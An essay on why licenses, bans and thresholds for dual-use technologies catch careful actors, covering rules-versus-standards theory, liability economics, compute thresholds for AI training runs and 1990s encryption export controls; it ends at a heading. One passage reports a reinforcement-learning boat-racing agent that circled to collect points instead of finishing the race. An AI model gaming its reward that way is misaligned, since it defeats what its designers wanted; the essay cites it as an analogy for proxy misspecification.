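# Why Licenses and Bans on Dual-Use Technologies Catch Careful Actors, and What This Means for Large AI Training Runs

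## What it means for a rule on an activity to catch too much

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour prohibits an experienced driver in a well-maintained car from going 60 on a dry, empty highway at noon. The limit exists to prevent accidents, but this driver is hardly more likely to have one at 60 than at 55. Legal scholars call such a rule overinclusive because it also covers cases in which the harm that lawmakers want to prevent would not occur. It is also underinclusive because it misses cases in which that harm would occur, such as when a tired driver goes 54 through fog.

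A highway speed limit delays a careful driver by a few minutes. Careful people lose more when a government bans or licenses a whole line of work because some people would do it badly. Governments have restricted encryption software, hacking tools and experiments on dangerous pathogens in this way, and lawmakers now face the same choice about large AI training runs. In each field, people who would do the work safely and for good ends need the same license, or face the same ban, as people who would not.

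### How a rule misses its purpose

The terms "underinclusive" and "overinclusive" come from an article on American constitutional law, Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek's "The Equal Protection of the Laws" (1949). Tussman and tenBroek compare the people who have the trait that a law names with the people who are a source of the "mischief" that the law is meant to prevent. A law is underinclusive if some sources of the mischief lack the trait, and overinclusive if some people with the trait are not sources of the mischief. Often the two groups only partly overlap, so the law is both. Their recent example of overinclusion was the wartime treatment of American citizens of Japanese ancestry, all of whom suffered because officials believed some of them were disloyal. Courts outside the United States also use the terms. The Supreme Court of India did so in a 1974 judgment quoted by SCC Online,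 an Indian legal publisher.

Whether a rule is overinclusive or underinclusive depends on its purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, shows this with "no vehicles in the park", a rule made famous by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. If the rule's only purpose is to spare visitors diesel fumes, it is overinclusive, since plenty of vehicles emit none. If its purpose is to stop loud music, it is underinclusive, since most loudspeakers are not in vehicles. People who disagree about whether a rule catches too much can therefore be disagreeing about what it is for. A rule meant to prevent accidents and misuse catches too much if it stops a careful AI developer, but a rule meant to slow the whole field does not.

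Frederick Schauer gives reasons to doubt that even a good drafter could avoid both errors in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), and he summarized the argument that year in an article, *Rules and the Rule of Law*. A rule covers a class of events, so it rests on a generalization, and most generalizations have exceptions. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, rests on a generalization about age and responsibility. Some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and some forty-year-olds drive terribly, so the rule errs in both directions from the start, and the people who set the age know it. Even a rule that seems to fit its purpose exactly may fail later, in a situation that nobody imagined when it was written.

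Schauer argues that if officials may make an exception whenever a rule produces a bad result, it is only a rule of thumb. If a police officer may let every driver who looks safe exceed the speed limit of 55, the limit guides her but does not bind her. On his account, a rule exists to the extent that officials follow its terms even where those terms give the wrong result judged by the rule's own purpose, so having a rule at all means accepting some overinclusion. Schauer treats this as a matter of degree. An official may judge each case on its merits and still count the value of keeping the rule among her reasons, and a rule with broad categories will usually give wrong results more often than one with narrow categories.

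Schauer also notices that narrowing a rule feels different from widening it. A restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign narrows its rule if it admits a well-behaved guide dog, and widens it if it turns away a bear. An official who narrows a rule seems to claim less power than one who widens it, but he warns that this impression depends on how bad one thinks each kind of official mistake is. The warning matters for dangerous technologies because exempting a laboratory that turns out to be careless could kill people, while admitting a guide dog that barks would not.

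### Why lawmakers accept a poor fit

Lawmakers could replace the 55 limit with an order to "drive safely". Lawyers call an open-ended command like this a standard, as opposed to a rule. An officer enforcing the 55 limit only has to measure speed, but one told to ensure safe driving has to decide at every stop what safety requires, and drivers have to guess what she will decide. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner weighed the losses from a poor fit between rule and purpose against the expense of deciding cases one by one and the losses from not knowing in advance how a case will come out.

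Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write, and a standard takes more work to apply. Suppose a good rule takes 1,000 hours to work out and one hour per case to apply, while a standard takes no time to write and eleven hours per case. Both take the same total time at 100 cases, and beyond that the rule takes less. This favors rules for things that millions of people do every day, and standards for conduct that is rare and varied. The largest AI training runs are rare, which is a reason to judge each on its merits. But a judgment that comes only after people have acted is not much use if the act may do irreparable damage.

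Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, a question he took up again in an encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A speed limit can have different numbers for rain, trucks and new drivers and still be a rule. So lawmakers can fix some overinclusion by adding detail. But someone has to know beforehand which details identify the safe cases, and with a new technology perhaps nobody does.

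### What a rule can attach to, and how hard it can bite

Ammonium nitrate is both a common fertilizer and an ingredient of explosives. A government that wants farmers but not bombers to have it can attach a rule to any of four things. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Target | Example | What an official has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The activity | Nobody may buy more than 50 kilograms | The weight on the receipt |
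| The actor | Only registered farms may buy | Whether the buyer is on the register |
| The use | Nobody may make explosives from it | What the buyer does with it |
| The harm | Whoever causes an explosion pays for the damage | Who caused the damage, and how much there is |

The first three are activity-based, entity-based and use-based rules. The fourth is liability, which in American law belongs largely to tort law. Posner's *Regulation (Agencies) versus Litigation (Courts)* (2010) describes tort law as providing remedies for injuries from negligence and other wrongs. Unlike a rule on quantity, a rule on use or harm leaves the careful farmer alone. It also takes effect later, because a government can see the weight on the receipt before anything has gone wrong but can see the crater only afterwards. Steven Shavell's model of liability and regulation addresses how long a government can safely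 wait.

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends regulating AI systems by their uses and impacts more than by their technical specifications, and using technical measures sparingly. This approach would spare many harmless developers, but it depends on someone noticing a harmful use in time to stop it.

Restrictions on any target vary in severity. A ban forbids the activity outright, as when no private person may buy ammonium nitrate. A license allows a person to do what the law otherwise forbids, such as a purchase permit that the police grant after a background check. A cap limits the size or amount of an activity for everyone, such as a limit of 100 tonnes stored at any site, and no applicant can have it lifted by proving care. In Kaplow's terms, the license is a hybrid, because a rule decides who has to apply and something closer to a standard may decide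 who gets the permit. If officials can tell good applicants from bad ones, the careful applicant loses only time and fees. If they cannot, the license has the same effect as a ban, with added paperwork, or as no rule at all.

### Why dual-use technologies make the problem acute

A dual-use technology serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Ammonium nitrate, for example, is used in both fertilizer and explosives. Inspectors can test a brake to see whether it is defective, but they cannot learn anything about a buyer by testing the fertilizer. In 1995, a truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Much of its explosive was ammonium nitrate that one of the plotters had bought in bags from a farm cooperative, in what looked like an ordinary sale.

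Actors without bad intent can still cause great harm through carelessness. In 2020 about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate exploded in the port of Beirut, which had stored it in a warehouse for years, and killed more than 200 people. An actor may have good intentions without competence, or competence without good intentions, and both qualities are hard to see from outside. Applicants for a license will all claim to be careful, and many careless ones will believe it. A background check may expose a criminal, but it is little help in identifying a sincere applicant who overrates his own precautions.

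AI adds a further difficulty because even an honest developer may be unable to tell a regulator how dangerous the finished model will be. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, describes both the hoped-for benefits in healthcare and drug discovery and the possible misuse of models for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. It adds that more capable models are likely to have dangerous capabilities not yet observed in existing ones.

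### Counting the computation in a training run

An AI model of the kind at issue here is a very large set of numbers inside a computer program. At first the numbers are arbitrary and the program's output is gibberish. The developer feeds the program an enormous quantity of text, images or other data, and after each batch the computer adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the output. This whole process is called a training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, used in training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. Legal thresholds have been set at 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the latter a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would need about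 3,200 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup>, and 20,000 such chips at full speed would need 58 days, so a run of that size requires a data center and a great deal of money.

Training compute is a proxy, an easily measured feature that stands in for the risk a rule is meant to address. Heim and Koessler argue that it is the most suitable metric currently available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks and regulators can quantify it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says that laws use training compute mainly because it is an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

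Both critics and defenders of compute thresholds accept that they are imperfect. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks rise gradually while a threshold sets a single cutoff, and that thresholds favor what officials can measure. In Tech Policy Press, *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance* warns that strict thresholds may hold back low-risk large models for climate science, materials research or public health. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, in Transformer, defends thresholds but grants that many large models may not pose the risks that regulators anticipate. It proposes using compute only as a first filter, then testing the model itself to decide whether the developer may release it.

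### How a proxy stops tracking its target

Some proxies fit well at first and later stop fitting. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* takes its term for this, "governance misspecification", from AI research, where engineers often cannot write down exactly what they want and reward something measurable instead. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and rewarded it for points rather than its place in the race. The program scored highest by driving in circles and collecting the same bonuses repeatedly, and it never finished the course. It did what the reward specified but not what the designers wanted. A law similarly has a purpose, a text that may contain proxies, and an effect once officials and courts apply it. Governance misspecification occurs when a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics, so that its effect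 fails to serve its purpose.

Sometimes a rule catches too much from the start. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars. Its definition of "autonomous vehicle" covered any car that could brake by itself to avoid a collision, as many new cars already could. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

The history of American export controls on supercomputers is closer to the case of AI. The controls were meant to keep powerful machines from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons, and they used speed as the proxy. In 1991 the rules defined a supercomputer as any machine that exceeded 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers made abroad soon caught up, American firms lost sales, and the government raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, to 85,000 million, more than 430 times the first figure.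 By then buyers could also link cheap uncontrolled computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The controls remained in force until 2006, and by the paper's estimate the metric bore no significant relation to the purpose for nearly seven years. The overinclusion was unusual in that some of the buyers may have been as dangerous as ever, but refusing them an American machine no longer kept them from getting such machines.

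The paper predicts the same for thresholds on training compute, because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. The paper argues that a fixed threshold therefore soon becomes both over- and underinclusive. The argument for underinclusiveness seems stronger, since better methods let developers build a dangerous model with a run below the threshold. But better methods also make runs above the threshold yield more capable models than before, so it is not obvious that the threshold will come to catch harmless runs. It will if its purpose is to catch only the most advanced models of the moment, or if defenses have improved in the meantime, but not necessarily if its purpose is to catch every model above a fixed level of danger.

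To counter drift, the paper recommends frequent review, quick amendment and a statement of purpose in the rule's text. The US Commerce Department has shown that amendment can be quick. The chipmaker Nvidia altered its AI chips to stay under the export limits of October 2022, and a year later the department issued new limits that covered the altered chips.

However, moving the threshold does not help a careful developer whose training run would exceed any threshold a government would sensibly set. Even a perfectly up-to-date threshold does not measure competence or intent. The developer's loss depends on the consequence of crossing the threshold, which may be a form to fill in, a test of the finished model, months of waiting for a license, or a refusal.

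## When catching careful actors costs more than the harm prevented

When a government stops a careful developer from training a model, society loses the model's potential benefits, such as help finding new drugs, but letting a careless developer go ahead risks a disaster. Officials who cannot tell the two apart will make both mistakes, and a rule is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds the value it destroys. Economists worked out much of this comparison for ordinary accidents in the 1980s.

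### Regulating beforehand or suing afterwards

In two 1984 journal papers, the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety rules set beforehand. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) names four things that decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

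His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives examples. Liability leaves precautions to the people who take the risk, which makes sense when they understand it best. A man cutting down a tree knows better than any agency whether it might hit his neighbor's garage. But people take too little care if they expect to avoid paying for some of the harm. A dam's owner may not have enough money to pay for the damage if it collapses, and a patient with lung cancer may never find out whether his workplace, medical X-rays or something else caused it. Regulation suits cases like these, especially if an agency is more likely to have the expertise to judge the risk. Running costs usually favor liability, because courts act only after someone is harmed, whereas an agency has to check everyone.

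Some features of large training runs favor liability, and others favor licensing. A developer knows more than an official about its own staff and precautions, which favors liability. But a disaster could cost far more than the developer owns, and the victims of a cyberattack might never learn which model the attackers used. Checking every developer is also cheaper than usual, since few companies can afford such runs.

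### One standard for unequal dangers

Shavell's model explains how a regulator who does her best can still end up with a rule that is too strict for some people and too lax for others. Each party spends an amount *x* on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability *p*(*x*) that it causes an accident, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident does harm *h*, which is larger for some parties than for others. Society wants each party to choose the *x* that minimizes

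*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*,

which means adding care until another dollar spent prevents only a dollar of expected harm. A party that could do more harm should therefore spend more.

Each party knows its own *h*, but the regulator knows only how *h* varies across the population. She therefore has to require the same level of care from everyone, and her best choice is the level that would suit a party of average danger. Parties less dangerous than average then have to take more care than is worthwhile, while more dangerous parties are allowed to take too little.

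Under liability, a party minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*q* min(*h*, *y*) instead, where *q* is the probability that victims sue and *y* is what the party owns. If victims always sue and the party can always pay, this is the same as society's sum, and parties take the right amount of care without a regulator. If suits are unlikely or assets are small, they take too little. Care still rises with the harm a party could cause, until that harm exceeds what the party owns.

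In Shavell's numerical example, harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best single standard requires everyone to spend $86.12 on precautions. That is the right amount only for a party that could do $55,000 of harm. Liability alone does better than this standard if parties own $80,000 and victims sue 90 percent of the time, or if parties own $70,000 and victims sue 65 percent of the time. The standard does better if parties own $60,000 and victims sue 50 percent of the time.

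Using both liability and regulation is often best. At $80,000 and 90 percent, the regulator can lower her standard to $70, because fear of a lawsuit already leads most parties to spend more than that. The standard then changes the behavior only of parties who could do less than about $13,000 of harm. Liability thus reduces overinclusion by letting the regulator require less of everyone. But at $60,000 and 50 percent, fear of a lawsuit is too weak to help, and the best standard goes back up to $86.12. A disaster that would bankrupt any AI developer is closer to this second case, so liability may do little to spare careful developers from a strict rule.

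Shavell also considers the case where only the regulator understands a danger common to all parties. If the parties underestimate the danger, they take too little care, which strengthens the case for regulation. If they overestimate it by enough, it is best to set no standard. An agency that had tested many companies' models might know of a danger that each company had missed, but an agency with fewer experts than the companies probably would not.

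Insurers might do part of the regulator's job. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines how well they could reduce harm from frontier AI, taking the liability law as given, and argues that liability without proof of fault generally helps because it makes it harder for developers to argue their way out of paying. An insurer would have to identify careless developers before it could charge them more, but it would then be treating developers individually, which Shavell's regulator cannot do.

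Liability can also discourage careful companies, which may drop a useful product for fear that a court will wrongly blame them for an accident. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that when an innovation benefits society more than the firm behind it, it can be worthwhile for regulators to learn beforehand how risky firms are and set standards accordingly. On this view, a good license can lead to more useful activity than lawsuits alone.

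### Ten hypothetical developers

In Shavell's model, a party that faces too strict a standard spends a few dollars too many but keeps operating. A ban forces a developer to stop, so overinclusion does much more harm. The following example is invented, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not to estimate real risks.

Ten developers each want to do one training run, and each run would bring society benefits worth 10. Eight are careful, and each of their runs has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster. The other two are careless, and each of their runs has a 2 percent chance. A disaster would do harm of 2,000, in the same units as the benefits.

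A careful run is then worth 10 − 0.001 × 2,000 = 8 on average, and a careless run is worth 10 − 0.02 × 2,000 = −30. With no rule, all eight careful developers and both careless ones go ahead, and the total is 64 − 60 = 4. A ban yields 0, slightly less than with no rule. A perfect license, which approves every careful developer and neither careless one, yields 64.

Real officials would make mistakes. Suppose a licensing office approves three quarters of the careful developers and one quarter of the careless ones, at a cost of 1 per approved run. On average it approves six careful runs, worth 48, and half a careless run, which loses 15. After costs of 6.5, society is left with 26.5. Refusing a careful developer is a false refusal, because its run would have done more good than harm, and approving a careless developer is a false approval. The two false refusals lose 16 and the average of half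 a false approval loses 15, so the two kinds of mistake do about equal damage.

This balance changes with the size of the disaster, and the table keeps everything else the same. The perfect license costs nothing to run, and the figures for the imperfect license already subtract costs.

| Harm of a disaster | A careful run | A careless run | No rule | Ban | Perfect license | Imperfect license |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
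| 400 | 9.6 | 2 | 80.8 | 0 | 80.8 | 52.1 |
| 2,000 | 8 | −30 | 4 | 0 | 64 | 26.5 |
| 4,000 | 6 | −70 | −92 | 0 | 48 | −5.5 |
| 20,000 | −10 | −390 | −860 | 0 | 0 | −261.5 |

At a harm of 400, even the careless runs do more good than harm, so every refusal is a mistake and it is best to have no rule. At 4,000, doing nothing is a bad choice, and the imperfect license is slightly worse than a ban. Before costs, a license beats a ban at this level only if careful developers are more than about 2.9 times as likely to get approval as careless ones, because the two careless runs would lose a total of 140 and the eight careful runs would gain a total of 48. The office in the example achieves a ratio of 3, which leaves a surplus of 1, less than its costs. At a harm of 2,000, even awarding licenses by lottery would beat a ban before costs, while at 8,000 the ratio would have to be almost 19.

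A stricter office might do better. Suppose it approves half of the careful developers and one in twenty of the careless ones. At a harm of 4,000, the approved careful runs bring in 24, the approved careless runs lose 7 and the costs are 4.1, so society gains 12.9. This office wrongly refuses twice as many careful developers as the other one, but it does more good because each false approval loses 70 at this level of harm, while each false refusal loses only 6.

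Once the harm exceeds 10,000, even a careful run does more harm than good on average. So at 20,000, a ban catches nobody wrongly, even though the developers are as careful as they were before.

### When only the careful obey

The figures so far assume that everyone obeys the rule. If only the careful developers obey a ban, then at a harm of 2,000 society loses the 64 their runs would have contributed and still has the two careless runs. The total is −60, which is worse than having no rule. At a harm of 4,000, a ban that all the careful developers obey has to stop more than about a third of the careless runs to be better than having no rule.

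A license has the same problem, though to a lesser degree. If the careless developers train without applying, the imperfect office still approves six careful runs at a harm of 2,000. The total is 48 − 6 − 60 = −18. Even a perfect license would only bring the total back to 4, the same as with no rule, because it would stop none of the careless developers.

However, developers who are careless about accidents may still obey the law. A well-known but careless company with a large data center may well apply for a license, since it could hardly hide a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Developers are more likely to avoid licensing if they mean harm, or if they can avoid it legally by moving to a country that doesn't require it.

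### Skill without good intentions

The example has treated the two careless developers as alike, but they can be equally dangerous for different reasons. Suppose one is sincere but incompetent, and the other is competent but willing to let criminals use its model. Suppose also that the licensing office tests only technical competence, refusing the incompetent developer every time and approving three quarters of the competent ones, whatever they intend. At a harm of 2,000, the result after costs is 18.75, compared with 26.5 under the original license. At 4,000, it is −16.5 even before costs. A test that reliably detects incompetence can therefore leave society worse off than a ban, because the developer willing to serve criminals passes as easily as the careful ones. A background check would miss the sincere but incompetent developer instead.

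Liability also affects these actors differently. A company that wants only profit has a reason to take care if it expects to pay for accidents. A lawsuit may not deter someone who wants to cause harm. A sincere but incompetent developer wants to avoid one but thinks he has already taken enough care. Shavell's basic model doesn't cover this developer, because all parties in it know how dangerous they are.

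### When well-meaning people decide alone

Harm can come about even if every developer is well-meaning and no one is less competent than the rest. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people each of whom could do something that affects everyone. Each will do it only if she believes that it would be good overall. Suppose it would in fact be harmful. If each of *N* people wrongly judges it to be good with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

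1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If five people each have an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41 percent, and the most optimistic of them decides for everybody. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia in 1859. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and had not, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

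The remedy is to stop individuals from deciding alone. Testing each person's character or skill would not help much here, since nobody in the group stands out. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people share what they know, hold a vote or defer to a law. Someone who has to decide alone can also ask what it would mean if she were the only one in favor, and lower her estimate accordingly. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety, and a conference at Asilomar in California settled on guidelines in February 1975. A license or cap on training runs could serve the same purpose. It would deliberately stop some sincere and able developers, because sincerity and ability do not show that their judgment is right this time.

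The 41 percent figure probably overstates the danger for AI. The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently, but AI developers read the same research and hire from the same universities. If all five always made the same mistake, the probability would be 10 percent. The formula also assumes that the act is equally harmful whoever does it. That assumption is more accurate for publishing a model, which anyone could then misuse, than for a training run, whose danger depends on the developer's precautions.

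The same arithmetic can also count against licensing because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, it applies equally when any one member of a group can block something good. If harmless training runs needed approval from all five of a group of agencies, and each agency had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting, the agencies would block about 41 percent of those runs. Separate national laws do not solve the problem either, since the most optimistic government may allow what all the others forbid.

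One objection to the whole argument is that acting alone has usually turned out well, as the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, though most people with access to it presumably thought that nobody should. Bostrom and colleagues grant that the objection may be right, but reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that a push toward it did them good. The objection has some force against a rule on whistleblowing or ordinary research, but less against a rule on acts that could do irreparable harm, because a long series of good results is little evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

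### How applicants shape the regulator's mistakes

The licensing office in the example approves fixed shares of the developers, as if all ten had applied. In practice developers choose whether to apply, and an office can use that choice to screen out careless ones. Suppose that meeting a safety requirement costs a careful developer 2 and a careless one 12, because the careless one has to rebuild its security from scratch. If each developer earns the whole 10 that its run is worth, the careless ones drop out. At a harm of 2,000, the total is 8 × (8 − 2) = 48, and officials don't have to judge which developers are careful. But a careless developer that expects to earn more than 12 would pay and go ahead.

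*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models such choices. A company knows more than the regulator about the quality of its product, such as a new drug. It can pay for a test whose result the regulator will see, pay to submit the product for approval, or give up. Companies with promising products tend to submit early, while those with weaker ones give up or keep testing in the hope of improving their record. The regulator can therefore deter companies from submitting the worst products, but she cannot reliably identify those just below her standard, so she approves some bad products and refuses some good ones.

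One drawback of higher application costs is that paying more shows greater confidence, so the regulator trusts the applications she receives and approves more of them, including more of the bad ones. The effect of a company's size depends on how long testing lasts. After short testing, false approvals are more likely for large firms, which can test cheaply, and false refusals are more likely for small firms. After long testing, the pattern reverses, because a small company that has kept paying for tests it can barely afford looks confident, whereas a large company that could have applied long ago looks as if it had a reason to wait. If something similar held for AI, a regulator who relied on a large developer's long record of tests could be misreading it.

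Carpenter and Ting tested the predictions about false approvals against drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They found consistent support for the less obvious prediction, that larger firms have fewer false approvals under some conditions. The data are observational, and Carpenter and Ting count errors by the regulator's own standard. If the regulator is too cautious, some of the refusals that are correct by that standard are false refusals from society's point of view.

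Carpenter and Ting did not test the predictions about false refusals, because it would be almost impossible to find out which drugs regulators everywhere had wrongly rejected. Two of their examples show that harm from an approved drug is easier to document than harm from a delayed one. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial showed that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes, and an FDA epidemiologist attributed between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths to it. A critic of the FDA estimated that the late arrival of one heart drug had led to more than 10,000 American deaths a year, but Carpenter and Ting note that he had no rigorous statistical method and that they know of no study confirming or refuting him. An official who fears blame therefore has a reason to refuse in doubtful cases.

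A list of refusals would also miss everyone who never applied. Carpenter and Ting had reliable records on 16,723 drugs that companies had tested on humans, and the companies submitted only 2,789 of these to the FDA. They abandoned the rest or left their status unresolved, in many cases no doubt for good reasons. There would be even less evidence for AI. A drug refused in one country may be shown to work in another, but there is no way to observe what a model could have done if nobody trains it.

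### What the ten-developer example leaves out

In the example, each run is worth 10 whatever the other developers do. In a real market, if the eight careful developers had to stop, the two careless ones might take over their customers and staff and go on to larger runs. A ban that only the careful obeyed would then be even worse than −60. Competition can also reduce the harm of a false refusal, because society loses little from refusing one careful developer if another is about to train a nearly identical model.

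The example also treats each developer as wholly responsible for its model, though other companies often adapt a general model for a particular use. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) formally models one general-purpose developer and one specialist that adapts its product. In this formal model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe. A lenient rule may therefore do harm beyond catching careful actors, though the formal model does not compare careful developers with careless ones.

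The example also leaves out learning. A careful run might show how to make later runs safer, which would make it worth more than 10 and increase the loss from refusing it. A short ban could also be valuable if officials used the time to find better tests. At a harm of 4,000, a ban beats the imperfect license by 5.5 a round, while the stricter license beats the ban by 12.9. A government that expected to develop the stricter license within a few years could reasonably ban runs until then. The ban would be harder to justify if people could learn to tell careful developers from careless ones only by watching them work.

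Most importantly, the example assumes that everyone knows the probabilities. Nobody knows them for real AI developers, and small differences of opinion can reverse the answer. If a disaster causes a harm of 2,000, a run is worth doing only if its chance of disaster is below 0.5 percent. An expert who puts a careful developer's risk at 0.1 percent values the run at 8, and one who puts it at 1 percent values it at −10, even if they agree about everything else. An official who gave both experts equal weight would estimate the risk at 0.55 percent, just above the threshold, and refuse the run. Someone who believes that no developer is yet competent enough to train the largest models would put all ten above the threshold and conclude that the ban causes no false refusals.

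## Export licenses for encryption, 1990s to 2000

In the early 1990s, American law put encryption software on the same list of munitions as missiles and tanks. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The same program can hide a shopper's credit card number from thieves and an army's orders from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but they needed a license to export it.

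### How the licensing worked

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the licensing procedure. A company that wanted to sell an encryption program abroad applied to the State Department, and the NSA judged the risk to national security. A license usually named the foreign buyer, the permitted uses and conditions such as a ban on resale. The State Department had no deadline and could refuse a license on the grounds that the sale was against the national interest. It did not have to give its reasons, some of which were classified, and the applicant could not appeal to a court.

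Companies could avoid most of this by selling weak encryption. From 1992, mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could move to a more lenient Commerce Department list, which required only one government review per product. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days with a single $83,000 computer. It tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would take about 2,750 years.

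Programs also use a second, longer kind of key to agree on the first, and the rules generally limited this kind to 512 bits. These longer keys are weaker than their length suggests, because mathematicians know much faster ways to break them than trying every possible key. The committee found no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

Officials tried to spare some harmless users. Products made only for banking could have keys of any length, and products that only checked a user's identity went to the lenient list. By unwritten practice, the State Department usually let banks and American-controlled companies have strong encryption for their own use. The first two exceptions were use-based and the third was entity-based, and in theory they removed much of the overinclusion.

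### Who the rules caught

Even favored applicants had trouble. One American bank wanted encryption for its branch in China, but the State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract. An information technology company asked to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts called approval a formality, but it was still waiting more than a year later. A multinational had a customer support office in China that belonged to a Chinese company, so the exception for American-controlled firms did not clearly apply. Intruders broke into the office and apparently copied computer files that encryption could have protected.

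Small software firms without export lawyers were the most likely to leave out encryption. One company even removed its identity checks, although the rules treated those leniently. Officials told the National Research Council committee that they approved nearly all applications, but companies replied that they did not apply when officials had already hinted at a refusal. These products, like the abandoned drugs in Carpenter and Ting's data, were therefore not counted as refusals.

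Academics could not be sure whether they were allowed to teach cryptography to foreign graduate students. Security researchers later faced similar doubts under controls on intrusion software. In 1993 Philip Zimmermann, who had written a free email encryption program called PGP, came under criminal investigation after someone else posted the program on the internet. Prosecutors closed the case in 1996 without charging him. The State Department let people export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which had working programs printed in it, but not a disk with the same programs. Critics objected that terrorists could type in the programs from the book.

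The rules also affected Americans who never exported anything. Netscape sold a boxed version of its browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States, but it limited the version on its website to 40 bits because foreigners could download it. Most American users took the more convenient download. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace it, but many would not. Companies could have made separate versions with strong encryption for the home market, but about half of their sales were abroad and supporting two versions was expensive. The committee concluded that export controls had weakened the encryption in many products sold in the United States.

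### What the NSA expected to lose

The government had good reason to value intercepted messages. In the intelligence chapter of its National Academies Press study, the committee describes how decoded Japanese messages helped the US Navy concentrate its limited forces before the Battle of Midway in 1942, and adds that signals intelligence had supported every American military operation since the Second World War. The committee also saw classified assessments and found that intercepts still produced information on many subjects. In 1997 the NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, told Congress that the country would lose intelligence, including intelligence on military targets, if it lifted the controls immediately. *The Encryption Debate* (Best, 1998), a report for Congress, explains that NSA officials expected American encryption software to become the standard for international business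 and feared that this would put vast quantities of important information out of reach.

The NSA could not solve this by licensing only trustworthy buyers. A harmless customer might later become a target, and someone else could copy an honest customer's program. As the National Research Council committee pointed out, people could make any number of copies from a single one taken abroad, and the hostile governments that most interested the NSA were the least likely to respect a ban on copying. The United States could prosecute or sue a foreign buyer who broke the conditions of a license, but this was slow and uncertain.

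Sales to harmless users also mattered in themselves. The committee observed that two copies of a good encryption program abroad were no plausible threat to national security, but 20 million might be. Most criminals use whatever the general public uses, so the NSA and the police benefited when ordinary people did not encrypt. If the rule was meant to keep strong encryption from becoming common, blocking a sale to a Danish dentist served that purpose. In that case, the rule was much less overinclusive than it looked to the dentist, though he still went without protection.

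The controls missed some of the most important targets, because major powers already used their own encryption, which was unbreakable for practical purposes. By March 1996 the security company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide. But many of the foreign ones the committee examined had serious flaws, and few came built into popular software. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, so the committee accepted that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption. It could not say by how much, because most Americans did not use encryption either, even though they could legally buy it.

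Nobody outside the government can say whether the delay's benefits outweighed its harms. That would require knowing which messages the NSA read that stronger exported encryption would have hidden, and what officials did with them. Best concluded that secrecy ruled out a full public analysis. Even the commercial losses were uncertain. The committee thought the affected market was worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year, but its high and low estimates differed by a factor of more than 100.

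### Bernstein's program

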